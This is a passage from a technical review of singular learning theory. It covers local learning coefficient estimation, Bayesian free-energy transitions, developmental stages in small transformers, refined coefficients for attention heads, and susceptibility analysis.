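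Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, accept that there is no clear way to check whether a checkpoint is at a minimum. They defend the method because a series of studies has found its estimates useful for following how networks develop. Hoogland and colleagues add that their estimates were stable throughout training once localization was strong enough. They suggest that the estimate might be the true LLC of a different loss function for which the checkpoint is in equilibrium, but they have not worked this out.

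Showing that the estimates are stable is weaker evidence than showing that they are accurate. A strong enough pull toward a checkpoint will keep the samples near it even if it isn't a minimum, and will also make the estimate depend more on the curvature of the loss.

### Absolute values and their order

Wang and colleagues say that they cannot guarantee the accuracy of any LLC value for a transformer. They do expect the order to be right, so that if one attention head has a higher estimate than another, its true value is also higher. (An LLC for a single head comes from letting only that head's weights vary.)

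The benchmark gives this some support. Hitchcock and Hoogland counted how often the estimates ranked two networks in the same order as the true values. The adaptive samplers got the order right most often in the larger networks, and they could do so at smaller step sizes than they needed for accurate values. Hoogland and colleagues also compared two ways of defining the loss for a small transformer. The two definitions gave different estimates at the final checkpoint but ranked the checkpoints in the same order. Neither test compares a transformer's estimates with true values, because the true values for transformers are unknown.

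### Dependence on the sampler's settings

Users of the method have to tune it for each new kind of network. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) reports that SGLD needed tuning just to be numerically stable. Existing theory doesn't determine which settings are right. Most proofs that SGLD converges assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with distance, and Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that this is false for any deep linear network with more than one layer. They regard why the sampler works near a solution as an open theoretical problem.

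Researchers usually respond by keeping the settings fixed and comparing only estimates made in the same way. Cullen and colleagues did this and treated the overall scale of their values as a product of the estimator. Hoogland and colleagues warn, however, that settings that work well at the end of training may make chains diverge at earlier checkpoints, so they also tested theirs on a selection of those.

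A better sampler can make such failures easier to notice. Hitchcock and Hoogland estimated the LLC of single attention heads in a four-layer transformer at several step sizes. RMSPropSGLD gave consistent curves over training and failed completely when the steps were too large, while plain SGLD could return a believable but wrong number with no warning.

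## Does a theory of Bayesian learning apply to networks trained by gradient descent?

The LLC is important largely because of Watanabe's free-energy formula, which is a theorem about Bayesian learning. Developers train networks by gradient descent, and nobody has proved that the theorem applies to networks trained this way.

### How the preferred solution changes with more data

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior φ, a probability distribution over weights before it has seen any data. After n samples, a region U of weight space has a share of the posterior proportional to

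$$Z_n(U)=\int_U e^{-nL_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw$$

The free energy F is −log Z, so a low free energy means a large share. Around a local minimum w\*, the full version of Watanabe's formula is

$$F_n(U)= nL_n(w^*)+\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n+O(1)$$

where m is the multiplicity and O(1) stands for terms that stay bounded as n grows. Researchers usually compare solutions on the first two terms only. Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.10 and a coefficient of 5, while solution B has a loss of 0.09 and a coefficient of 20.

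| Samples n | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 134.5 | 228.2 | A |
| 10,000 | 1,046.1 | 1,084.2 | A |
| 14,400 | 1,487.9 | 1,487.5 | About equal |
| 20,000 | 2,049.5 | 1,998.1 | B |

The posterior switches from A to B when n/log n equals the difference in coefficients divided by the difference in loss, here 15/0.01 = 1,500. The switch is abrupt because the odds depend exponentially on the free energies. The posterior goes from 99% on A to 99% on B over about 1,000 additional samples. If the two losses were equal, the solution with the lower coefficient would have the higher posterior probability at every n.

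In this formula, n is the number of samples, and the posterior covers all of weight space. It can therefore shift between distant regions without passing through the weights in between. Training follows a single path, one step at a time, and may go over the same data repeatedly. A switch in the posterior therefore doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will make the same move, or predict the step at which it would.

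### Polygons in the toy model of superposition

The toy model in which Chen and colleagues looked for both kinds of transition has only 18 weights. In each input, one of the six features is a random number between 0 and 1 and the rest are zero. The network's output is

$$f(x)=\text{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx+b)$$

Each input feature corresponds to an arrow in the plane, given by a column of W. Chen and colleagues proved that several regular polygons formed by these arrows are critical points of the loss. The main ones are:

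| Arrangement | Loss | Learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Square, with a constant guess for one ignored feature | 0.104 | About 5.8 (estimated) |
| Pentagon | 0.0687 | 7 |
| Pentagon, with a constant guess for the ignored feature | 0.0618 | 8.5 |
| Hexagon | 0.0482 | 8.5 |

The pentagon does not represent one feature, so that feature's two weights and its bias can vary without changing the loss. The hexagon fixes all three, which adds 3/2 to the coefficient. The constant prediction is 1/12, the average value of a feature.

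With only the two main terms, the posterior should switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at about n = 445. Including the prior raises the prediction to 601, because the prior favors small weights and the hexagon's arrows are longer. When Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior, using ten datasets at each sample size, the switch came between 600 and 700. Below about 400, the samples became hard to classify.

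Chen and colleagues started some gradient descent runs near a square and others at weights sampled from the posterior for n = 100. The loss leveled off at values matching the known critical points. Runs moved between variants of the square, from a square to the pentagon, and from there to the pentagon with a constant guess. Each of these transitions lowered the loss and raised the estimated LLC. But no run went from the pentagon to the hexagon, the one transition that sampling had clearly confirmed in the posterior. Chen and colleagues suggest that this transition may be possible under gradient descent but very unlikely at any given step.

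They therefore conjecture that every dynamical transition has an underlying Bayesian transition, but not the reverse, and call this the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. A posterior transition may have no match in training if the two regions are far apart or a high barrier separates them. To test the hypothesis, they calculated free-energy curves for the eight kinds of transition seen in training, using estimated coefficients where they had no exact ones. The curves suggest a matching Bayesian transition for six of the eight. The other two would happen at such small n that the result was inconclusive.

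### A general solution that gives way to a specialized one

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) used the same tradeoff to explain why some transformers learn a general method and then abandon it. The main model had 2.65 million weights. Each training sequence contained 16 pairs (x, y), where x was a list of eight random numbers and y was a weighted sum of them plus noise. The weighting, called the task, stayed the same throughout a sequence and came from a fixed set of M tasks. The model had to predict each y from its x and the pairs before it.

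One good method is ridge regression, which fits a task to the earlier pairs while keeping its numbers small. It also works on tasks the model has never seen. The specialized method is to memorize the M training tasks and average them, giving task t with index m a weight proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j-t_m\cdot x_j)^2\Big)$$

where σ² is the variance of the noise. Tasks that fit the earlier pairs count most. This gives the lowest possible loss on the training tasks but does worse on new ones.

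With 16 to 128 tasks, the models first approached ridge regression, so their loss on new tasks fell. Then they specialized, and that loss began to rise at about step 2,600 with 16 tasks and step 14,700 with 128. With very few tasks, models went straight to the specialized method, and with 362 or more they stayed with ridge regression until training ended at step 150,000.

The free-energy formula may explain this pattern. When M is small, the specialized solution is both more accurate and simpler, so nothing favors ridge regression. As M grows, the specialized solution has to memorize more tasks, which raises its LLC. Its accuracy advantage also shrinks, because ridge regression is nearly optimal for a large set of tasks. Both changes delay the switch from ridge regression to the specialized solution. At intermediate M, the formula favors ridge regression early and the specialized solution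 later. At high M, the switch may come too late to observe.

Carroll and colleagues checked the two trends in fully trained models. The difference in loss shrank as M grew, and the LLC of the specialized models rose above that of ridge regression at about the value of M where the detour began. Above 32 tasks, however, the LLC unexpectedly leveled off, perhaps because the models only approximated the specialized method.

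The formula also predicts that every model with a finite set of tasks should eventually specialize, but the models with 362 or more tasks did not. Carroll and colleagues considered whether these models were too small, had trained for too few steps or had lost the ability to change, but reached no firm conclusion. The LLC measured during training also gives mixed support. It jumped near the turn for some of the smaller intermediate values of M, as expected, but did not clearly jump for the larger ones.

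### From loss to regret

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended the theorem to reinforcement learning. They replaced the loss with regret, G, the gap between the best achievable average reward and the network's own. Rewards don't come with a likelihood, so they defined a generalized posterior proportional to exp(−nG) times the prior, with G estimated from n episodes. They then proved that

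$$F_n(U)=nG_n(w^*)+\lambda\log n+\text{smaller terms}$$

The proof requires that no episode can turn out better than the best average result achievable from its starting position. This is true if actions have predictable effects, but it can fail in environments that involve chance.

In one experiment, a network learned to guide a mouse to cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In the main setting, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random place in the rest. Early in training, the mouse moved up or left with equal probability, whatever it saw. Later it headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if that was on the way. Finally it went straight to the cheese, wherever the cheese was. Across 25 runs, the average LLC estimates in these three phases were 28, 126 and 329. Regret fell sharply at the transitions between phases. In some other settings, runs skipped the middle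 phase.

The theory predicted this direction of change, but other explanations could too. A policy that responds to more of its surroundings probably needs more tightly constrained weights, regardless of how training produces it. Elliott and colleagues describe the precise relation between their posterior and gradient descent as an open problem.

They also draw a lesson for AI alignment. If training had stopped in the second phase, the mouse would have seemed to seek cheese whenever the cheese was in the corner, when it was really heading for the corner. This is an example of the risk Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues described, that learning may favor a simpler solution than the developers intended. By the formula, the posterior gives more weight to the simpler policy when its LLC is lower by more than n/log n times its extra regret.

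### Does gradient descent sample like a posterior?

Mingard and colleagues tested this directly in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). For several standard networks and datasets, they estimated how often SGD reached each function that fits the training set perfectly. They compared these frequencies with the functions' probabilities under the Bayesian posterior, also given a perfect fit. The frequencies and probabilities correlated closely, even among the small fraction of functions with high probability. They concluded that SGD acts like a Bayesian learner to a first approximation, and that the choice of optimizer has smaller effects.

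This is good evidence that the posterior can predict where training ends. It is much weaker evidence about earlier stages of training, because the comparison covers only networks that have already reached zero training error. The comparison also concerns functions, while the free-energy formula compares regions of weight space.

Theoretical arguments for the resemblance have similar limits. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), SGD would behave like Langevin sampling if its gradient noise were equally strong in every direction and the same everywhere in weight space. Real gradient noise generally meets neither condition. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) analyzes SGD with a constant learning rate, which approaches an optimum and then keeps moving around it. With suitable settings, this movement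 approximates a posterior near that optimum, but the analysis doesn't predict when training will leave one solution for another.

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) rely on the resemblance between Bayesian learning and gradient descent when they alter training data to select between two algorithms. They acknowledge that the resemblance "remains a hypothesis rather than a theorem", but they count the success of their interventions as further evidence for it.

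### The dispute over what the theory explains

Even if SGD sampled perfectly from the posterior, singular learning theory might not explain why networks generalize, as Skalse (2023) argued in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. Classical statistics already guarantees that any well-behaved learner generalizes with unlimited data. The puzzle is why neural networks generalize with little data for their size, which Skalse attributed to a bias toward simple functions. Explaining that bias requires knowing which functions most settings of the weights produce. Skalse argued that singular learning theory abstracts away from this relation between weights and functions, as well as from the prior.

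Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, replied that the learning coefficient depends on both. He also pointed to Watanabe's result for the expected generalization error of a Bayesian learner, measured as the divergence between the true distribution and the learner's predictions:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{error}]\approx\frac{\lambda}{n}$$

With a coefficient of 20 and 10,000 samples, the error would be about 0.002 nats. So the theory does address generalization, but Foré conceded that practitioners rarely do full Bayesian learning and often care about small samples.

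Much of the disagreement was about what "simple" means. Skalse built an example in which the theory favors an intuitively complicated function. Similarly, in a contrived model from Lau and colleagues, a random lookup table has the lower local learning coefficient (LLC). In the discussion of *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, a defender of the theory agreed that the LLC and the length of the shortest program for a function may measure different things.

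Dmitry Vaintrob accepts the theorem but questions its use with realistic amounts of data. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, he argues that the errors with a finite number of samples, n, could be enormous in networks with many weights. The theorem also describes the exact shape of the loss at its minimum, which may matter only at huge n. For example, if the loss is w⁴ + 0.0001w², the second term dominates extremely close to zero, so the LLC is 1/2. But with far fewer than 100 million samples, the posterior is so spread out that the first term dominates over most of it, and it behaves as if the LLC were 1/4.

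In *Dmitry Vaintrob's Shortform*, Vaintrob objects to assuming that the exact singularity explains the measurements, though he doesn't dispute the measurements themselves. His concern is reasonable even for a tiny network, because including the prior, which the two-term formula leaves out, moved the toy model's predicted switch from 445 samples to 601.

### When the learning coefficient falls

The LLC sometimes falls during training, although under the standard account it should rise, because training lowers the loss by moving to more complex solutions. In every run of the mouse experiment, the estimated LLC declined gradually during the last phase, while the policy hardly changed. Carroll and colleagues saw a decline late in training for every number of tasks they tested. Hoogland and colleagues had previously found a decline in similar regression models, at about the time that many weights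 in some parts of the network shrank to zero.

These declines are a problem for the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. If a change lowers both the loss and the LLC, the two main terms favor the later solution at every n, so they cannot make the posterior switch from the earlier solution to the later one as n grows. Carroll and colleagues note that the smaller terms could produce a switch, for example if the prior strongly disfavored the later solution, but these terms are less well understood.

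Grokking raises the same difficulty. Cullen and colleagues describe it as a move from a memorizing solution to a generalizing one with a lower LLC, when both have almost no training loss. The generalizing solution has higher posterior probability, yet SGD may take a long time to reach it. The dataset stays fixed, so a growing n can't trigger the move. Cullen and colleagues therefore use the LLC only to rank the two solutions, and attribute the delay to optimization dynamics.

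## Do changes in the learning coefficient mark stages of learning?

The free-energy formula can't predict when gradient descent will move from one solution to another, but the estimated LLC may still be useful. If a network reorganizes during training, the amount of freedom in its weights will probably change too. A curve of the LLC over training might therefore show researchers when to look for new structure, even if they don't know what that structure is.

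Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tested whether changes in the learning coefficient mark stages of learning in two small transformers. One was a language model with two layers of attention heads, no MLPs and about 3 million weights, trained for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens from the Pile. Researchers already knew that models of this kind form an induction circuit, so the team could expect one here. The other had about 50,000 weights and learned to solve regression problems from examples.

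### From an LLC curve to stage boundaries

Hoogland and colleagues place a stage boundary wherever the local learning coefficient levels off. They reason by analogy with Bayesian learning, in which the posterior stays near one solution for a while before shifting to another.

They estimated the LLC of the language model every 100 steps and that of the regression model at 190 checkpoints. They then fitted a smooth curve to the estimates and calculated its slope against the logarithm of the training step t:

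$$\frac{d\hat\lambda}{d\log t}=t\,\frac{d\hat\lambda}{dt}$$

The slope passes through zero at a peak or trough. If the curve pauses partway through a rise or fall, the slope may shrink without reaching zero. The team counts such a pause as a boundary if the size of the slope is below a chosen threshold and smaller than at neighboring points.

Once researchers have chosen the settings, a program can find the boundaries without further judgment, but the result depends on the checkpoint spacing, the smoothing, the threshold and the use of log t instead of t. Plotted against log t, an LLC that rises by one unit every 1,000 steps has a slope of 1 at step 1,000 and 20 at step 20,000, so late in training the LLC must change much more slowly per step to count as a pause. The peaks and troughs of a given curve are in the same place on either scale, so pauses are less secure boundaries than peaks and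 troughs. In the language model, the boundaries at steps 900 and 17,000 are pauses.

### Five stages in a language model

Hoogland and colleagues used the LLC curve to divide the language model's training into five stages, then looked for changes in the model that coincided with those stages.

| Steps | Change in loss (nats) | Change in LLC | What developed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Prediction from pairs of tokens |
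| 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Use of position, common longer sequences |
| 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.6 | Previous-token heads |
| 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.6 | Induction heads |
| 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.8 | Nothing identified |

To test whether the model was learning pairs, they compared its predictions p with q, the observed frequency of each next token t′ after the current token t:

$$B=-\sum_{t'} q(t'\mid t)\,\log p(t'\mid\text{context})$$

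This score was lowest around step 900, at only 0.3 nats above the lowest possible value. The model was then predicting almost entirely from the current token. The team had cut the vocabulary to 5,000 tokens, which makes each pair of tokens more frequent, and they think this may have made the plateau at step 900 more prominent.

The model's only direct information about the order of tokens is its positional embedding, a learned list of numbers for each position in the text. Setting these numbers to zero barely changed the loss before step 900 but raised it afterward. By step 6,400, 94.2% of the variation in the embedding lay along one principal component. A random walk would give about 61%, so the model had probably arranged the positions roughly along a line.

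In the same stage, the model got better at finishing common three- or four-token sequences, such as "Linux", which its tokenizer splits into three tokens. The team checked that this was more than a general improvement by comparing the loss on 1,000 such sequences with the loss on ordinary text at the same position.

Two first-layer heads then attended increasingly to the previous token between steps 6,500 and 17,000. From step 8,500, the prefix-matching scores of two second-layer heads also rose, and the model gained more from earlier text.

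### Changes that don't fit the boundaries

The induction circuit had begun to form well before step 6,500. Hoogland and colleagues measured how much the keys of each second-layer head depend on what each first-layer head writes, using the K-composition score

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}W_{OV}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}\rVert_F\,\lVert W_{OV}\rVert_F}$$

Here W_OV describes what the earlier head writes, and W_QK describes how the later head matches queries to keys. The future induction heads began to compose with first-layer heads near step 900, thousands of steps before the induction circuit affected the model's behavior. A stage boundary can therefore mark when a circuit becomes visible in attention patterns and predictions, rather than when it starts to form. However, this early signal was not very specific, because the future induction heads composed with several first-layer heads. Their composition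 scores with the heads that were not becoming previous-token heads dropped only later.

The team also could not say what happened in the last stage. The loss fell by 0.34 nats after step 17,000, nearly twice as much as between steps 6,500 and 8,500, so the model was still learning something that their measures did not detect. LLC estimates late in training were noisy, and the last stage may contain several smaller stages.

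A one-layer language model also came closest to predicting from token pairs, and began using position, at step 900. But its LLC curve had an earlier boundary, followed by an unexplained fall between steps 400 and 900. A one-layer model can't form the two-layer induction circuit, so a fall in the LLC doesn't by itself show that this circuit is about to appear.

### Weight collapse in the regression model

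As in the experiment by Carroll and colleagues, the regression model used the earlier (x, y) pairs in a sequence to predict the next y, a noisy weighted sum of the numbers in x. Here each sequence had up to eight pairs, each x had four numbers, and the weights were new for each sequence.

| Steps | Change in squared error | Change in LLC | What developed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Predictions close to zero for every input |
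| 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Use of earlier pairs |
| 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Weight collapse, worse results on large inputs |
| 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Collapse spreads to earlier layers |
| 320,000–500,000 | −0.03 | +3.6 | Nothing identified |

Zero is the best guess for a model that ignores the earlier pairs, because the weightings average to zero. Like the language model, this one first learned the best prediction available from the current token alone.

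The LLC then fell for 280,000 steps while the error hardly changed. Carroll and colleagues call these two periods "collapse" stages because some of the model's weights shrank toward zero. Just before its output, the model normalizes its 64 activations, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds a learned constant. Most of these learned weights shrank during the collapse. If both the weight and the constant for an activation are exactly zero, the result is zero, so the weights that later multiply it have no effect on the output. Each weight that becomes unused in this way lowers the LLC by 1/2.

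Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the fall. They can't calculate how much, because it is unclear how close to zero a weight must be before it stops constraining the others. The training schedule may also have contributed, since the learning rate rose until step 250,000 and Lau and colleagues had found that higher learning rates gave lower LLCs in an image classifier.

While the LLC was falling, the model kept improving on typical sequences but got worse on sequences where x was unusually large. The ordinary test loss would not show this drop in robustness.

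Some distinct changes in behavior also fell within a single LLC stage. Between steps 1,000 and 4,000, the model's predictions for unusual inputs shrank rapidly, and by step 23,000 it had recovered on moderately unusual ones. At about the same point, it stopped getting better at using the later pairs in a sequence but kept getting better at using the first few. The LLC's rise of 3.6 in the last stage may not be real, since it is smaller than the typical spread of 4.2 between repeated estimates with different random noise.

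### Do other measures give the same stages?

For the regression model, Hoogland and colleagues also tracked two Hessian statistics, the trace and the largest eigenvalue. Both rose with the LLC at first but began to fall at about step 20,000, while the LLC was still rising. They turned upward again at about step 120,000, close to the LLC boundary at 126,000, but did not show the other three boundaries. Two of those three, at steps 1,000 and 40,000, are easy to see in the loss. The third, at step 320,000, appears in neither the loss nor the Hessian statistics, and the stage after it is the only one with no identified change.

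The Hessian did better on the language model. In their 2024 work on attention heads, Wang and colleagues found that its trace seemed to show the boundaries at steps 900 and 8,500, but not the one at 6,500. After step 17,000 the trace kept rising, while the LLC nearly leveled off. Agreement between the two is useful evidence because the trace depends only on the checkpoint, while the LLC estimate uses many points around it. The boundary at step 900 is therefore more credible than if only the LLC's pause supported it.

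Changing the sampler's settings can move the boundary of a stage. Wang and colleagues remeasured the same training run with a slightly lower sampler temperature and text from many sources. The drop in the LLC that had lasted from step 6,500 to 8,500 now lasted from about 5,500 to 8,000 on some datasets and flattened out on others. They think the new settings are a more likely cause of these changes than the new datasets.

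*Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) notes that researchers have hardly studied how temperature affects LLC estimates for transformers, beyond choosing a workable value. It also develops a suggestion by Hoogland and colleagues that the estimator in effect uses a different loss, which might count only the patterns the model has already learned. If so, the temperature could affect which patterns count, and a stage boundary would depend partly on the temperature chosen.

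### Correlation and hindsight

Hoogland and colleagues found that changes in the LLC coincided with changes in structure and behavior, but they did not change one to see whether the other followed. An earlier preprint of the study had a stronger title, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. The published version replaces "Drives" with "and" and describes the results as suggestive evidence of a link.

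The researchers chose many of their measures to suit each model and looked for changes that matched stages they had already found. Some stages, such as the language model's second stage of 5,600 steps, are long enough that a measure could easily change within them by chance. A fairer test would fix the measures in advance, then compare the stage boundaries based on the local learning coefficient (LLC) with randomly placed ones.

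In the mouse experiment by Elliott and colleagues, the phases are clearly defined by behavior, and the LLC rose quickly when the behavior changed. This makes it less likely that researchers searched until they found a measure that matched the LLC curve. The result is still only a correlation, in a network trained on a very simple task.

Causal evidence requires intervening during training. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) intervened on attention rather than the LLC. They found that attention patterns improve gradually during the plateau, and that the intervention greatly changes how long the plateau lasts. A similar test for the regression model would stop the normalization weights from collapsing. If the LLC still fell, the collapse could not be the main cause. If the LLC stopped falling and the model also stayed robust to large inputs, the evidence linking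 the collapse, the LLC and robustness would be much stronger.

The evidence is also retrospective. As Barez and colleagues point out, researchers have used the LLC to identify transitions after training and match them to known events, but nobody has used it to predict one in advance.

### Measuring one component at a time

An LLC for the whole network doesn't show which component changed. Wang and colleagues therefore defined refined LLCs. They split the weights into v, the weights of one component, and u, all the others. They keep u fixed at its value in the checkpoint and let only v vary. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby values of v that raise the loss on a chosen dataset q′ by less than ε. Then

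$$\lambda(w^*;v,q')=-\lim_{\varepsilon\to 0}\log_2\frac{V(\varepsilon/2)}{V(\varepsilon)}$$

A weight-refined local learning coefficient (LLC) varies the weights of one component and uses the original training data. It is the number of extra bits of information about the component needed to halve the permitted error. A data-refined LLC varies all the weights but uses different data. Researchers can also combine the two refinements.

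The estimator needs only small changes. At each SGLD step, the program calculates the gradient on a batch from q′ but applies the update and the noise only to v. It then averages the excess loss on q′ as before.

The refined LLCs of different components don't add up to the LLC of the whole network. If the loss for two weights u and v is (u + v)², varying either weight alone gives an LLC of 1/2, and so does varying both together. A head's refined LLC therefore measures how tightly the data constrain that head while the rest of the network stays fixed.

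### Telling attention heads apart

Wang and colleagues applied these measures to the same two-layer language model, which has 16 attention heads. To identify each head's function independently of the LLC, they replaced the head's output with its average value and collected the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most. They then sorted these tokens by the pattern needed to predict them, partly with a program and partly by hand. They identified two previous-token heads, one head that attends to the current token, two induction heads and eleven "multigram" heads. A multigram is a common series of tokens that may have gaps, such as "prevent … from".

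The heads' LLC curves looked alike early in training and then diverged. Wang and colleagues grouped the curves with k-means clustering, which puts each curve in the group with the nearest average. The groups matched the types of head, and three other clustering methods mostly agreed. In the second layer, multigram heads with higher LLCs had memorized a larger number of distinct sequences. The induction heads, which follow a simple rule, had low LLCs. These results fit the idea that the LLC measures the amount of information in a component.

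Wang and colleagues chose the number of groups by eye. Each layer had only eight curves, too few for standard measures of cluster quality to help. Some methods that need less compute gave similar information. For example, one ablation replaces a head's output with its output on another text, and it ranked the heads in nearly the same order as the LLCs at the end of training. But the final LLCs alone were not enough to group the heads with confidence, so the team needed the whole curves.

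Some features of the heads were clearer in the ablation scores, and others in the LLC curves. Ablation scores showed that one first-layer head was unusual for much of training, when it attended mainly to spaces. Its LLC curve placed it more clearly with the other multigram heads, which it came to resemble. One of the induction heads also stood out more clearly in the LLC curves than in the ablation scores.

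### Two induction heads with different jobs

On ordinary text, the two induction heads had almost the same LLC at the end of training. When Wang and colleagues estimated their LLCs on computer code, one head's was clearly higher. They predicted that this head specialized in the kinds of repetition common in code. They then found more punctuation and special characters among the tokens that depended most on this head than among those that depended most on the other.

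The measurements on code also suggested that this head had formed several thousand steps after the other. To check, Wang and colleagues ablated one induction head at a time and measured how well the model could still use earlier text. Each head improved this ability at a different time, close to the peak in that head's LLC on code. Hoogland and colleagues had placed the formation of both heads in a single stage.

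This is better evidence than a match found afterward, because the LLC led to a prediction that another method then supported. But the prediction about code was fairly loose, and the supporting examples came from the same small model.

### The multigram circuit

Wang and colleagues also used refined LLCs to look for a circuit that nobody had described. A single attention head can learn simple multigrams, but more complex ones may need heads in both layers. The team suspected that when heads in the two layers began to work together, they would lose some of the simple multigrams they had learned separately.

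To test this, Wang and colleagues trained a separate one-layer transformer and defined the loss as the difference between its predictions and those of the two-layer model. The LLCs computed with this loss indicate how much information each head holds about the patterns that one layer can handle. Between steps 6,500 and 8,500, these LLCs began to fall for the multigram heads in the first layer and rose for heads in the second. The fall was surprising because ablation suggested that the first-layer heads had helped predict multigrams throughout training. Wang and colleagues proposed that these heads were passing some simple patterns to the second layer and beginning to support the heads there.

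They checked this in three ways:

- They compared which tokens depended on each head at step 8,500 and at the end. A first-layer head had at first predicted "ago" in phrases such as "one year ago", and a second-layer head later took over this job. Another first-layer head stopped completing words such as "Fitzgerald" and came to help with brackets.
- They removed the first-layer multigram heads' contribution to one second-layer head that closes brackets, while leaving the rest of the network intact. By the end of training, this raised the loss on nested brackets but had little effect on simple ones. The effect on nested brackets appeared at about the time the LLCs had suggested.
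- They calculated composition scores between the multigram heads in the two layers. The scores fell between steps 900 and 6,500, then rose together after step 8,500.

The bracket experiment gives the strongest support, because it shows that the second-layer head used information from the first-layer multigram heads. But it tested only one second-layer head, and only on artificial sentences with parentheses. The evidence that the other multigram heads belong to the same circuit comes from composition scores and from examples of patterns that moved between layers.

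## What do susceptibilities reveal about a network?

Susceptibilities measure how a network would respond to a slight change in its training data. Researchers can use them to find which patterns in the data constrain a component, whereas a refined LLC measures only how tightly the data constrain it.

The term "susceptibility" comes from physics. A weak magnetic field slightly changes a material's magnetization, and the magnetic susceptibility is the rate of that change at zero field. It is positive if the material's spins line up with the field and negative if the material opposes it. Physicists can use this response to learn about the material's internal structure without taking it apart.

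Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, applied this idea to neural networks. Their "field" is a small shift of the training data from the original distribution q toward another one, q′, for example from general text toward computer code:

$$q_h = (1-h)\,q + h\,q'$$

An observable φ, which is any function of the weights, takes the place of the magnetization. The susceptibility is the rate at which its posterior average changes:

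$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{d}{dh}\langle\phi\rangle_h\Big|_{h=0}$$

As in the LLC estimator, nβ sets how strongly the loss counts in the posterior.

### Why no retraining is needed

Let ΔL(w) be the loss of the weights w on q′ minus their loss on q. The loss on the shifted data is L + hΔL, so the shift multiplies the posterior probability of each w by e^(−nβhΔL(w)), up to a constant. The new average of the observable is

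$$\langle\phi\rangle_h=\frac{\langle\phi\,e^{-n\beta h\Delta L}\rangle}{\langle e^{-n\beta h\Delta L}\rangle}$$

where the averages on the right use the original posterior. Differentiating at h = 0 gives −nβ(⟨φΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩). The expression in parentheses is the covariance of φ and ΔL, so

$$\chi = -\text{Cov}[\phi,\Delta L]$$

The shift moves probability from weights that do badly on the new data to weights that do well. If the observable is usually higher for weights that do badly, its average falls. Samples from the original posterior are therefore enough to calculate the response.

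Suppose the sampler returns four equally likely settings of the weights. The last column shows their probabilities after a shift of h = 0.01, with nβ = 30.

| Observable φ | Loss difference ΔL | Product of deviations from the averages | Probability after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.3 | 0.45 | 27.3% |
| 2 | −0.1 | 0.05 | 25.7% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 24.2% |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 22.8% |

The average product is 0.25, so the covariance is 0.25 and the susceptibility is −0.25. The formula predicts that the observable's average will fall from 2.5 by 0.25 × 30 × 0.01, to 2.425. The new probabilities give the same answer to three decimal places.

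### Tokens, components and the response matrix

To study one component, such as an attention head, Baker and colleagues let only its weights vary and use the excess loss as the observable. Wang and Murfet describe the average of this observable as indicating how much "slack" the head has. This average multiplied by nβ is the head's estimated refined LLC, so the susceptibility is roughly the rate at which that LLC changes as the data shift.

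The smallest possible shift gives slightly more weight to a single token y in a single context x. The component's per-token susceptibility is

$$\chi^{C}_{xy}=-\text{Cov}[\phi_C,\ \ell_{xy}-L]$$

where ℓ is the loss on that token. The response to any larger shift is an average of these values, weighted by how often q′ produces each token.

Baker and colleagues interpret the sign of a susceptibility after subtracting the head's average over all tokens. A negative value means that changes to the head that raise the overall loss also tend to raise the loss on this token, which suggests that the head helps predict it. They call this expression. They use the term suppression for a positive value, which means that such changes tend to lower the loss on the token, so the head probably makes the token less likely.

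The values form a response matrix with a row for each token and a column for each component. Singular value decomposition writes this matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$X=\sum_k s_k\,u_k v_k^{\top}$$

Each singular vector u assigns a number to every token, its partner v assigns a number to every component, and the singular value s measures how strongly the two are linked. Suppose head 1 has a susceptibility of −1 on repeated names and +1 on word endings, while head 2 has the opposite values. One pair of singular vectors then describes the whole matrix of susceptibilities, linking the contrast between the two kinds of token to the contrast between the two heads. Baker and colleagues call the search for such pairs structural inference.

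### Separating induction heads from multigram heads

They tested it on the two-layer language model with 3 million weights. Researchers had already sorted that model's heads using ablation and refined LLCs. They took 20,000 tokens from each dataset, standardized each head's values and analyzed the two layers separately.

The first component accounted for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. All the heads responded alike, with positive values on word endings, repeated pairs and closing brackets, and negative values on spaces and the starts of words. Baker and colleagues think this reflects the model's ability to divide text into words. But part of the pattern may come from how they compute susceptibilities. They use one set of samples in which only the head's weights vary and another in which all the weights vary. The second set adds the same pattern over tokens to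 every head's column, scaled by that head's average excess loss.

The second component had positive loadings for the heads in the induction circuit (the two induction heads, the two previous-token heads and the current-token head) and negative loadings for the remaining heads, including the multigram heads. In the data, it separated repeated pairs of tokens from word endings. The induction circuit therefore tended to express repetitions, while the other heads suppressed them.

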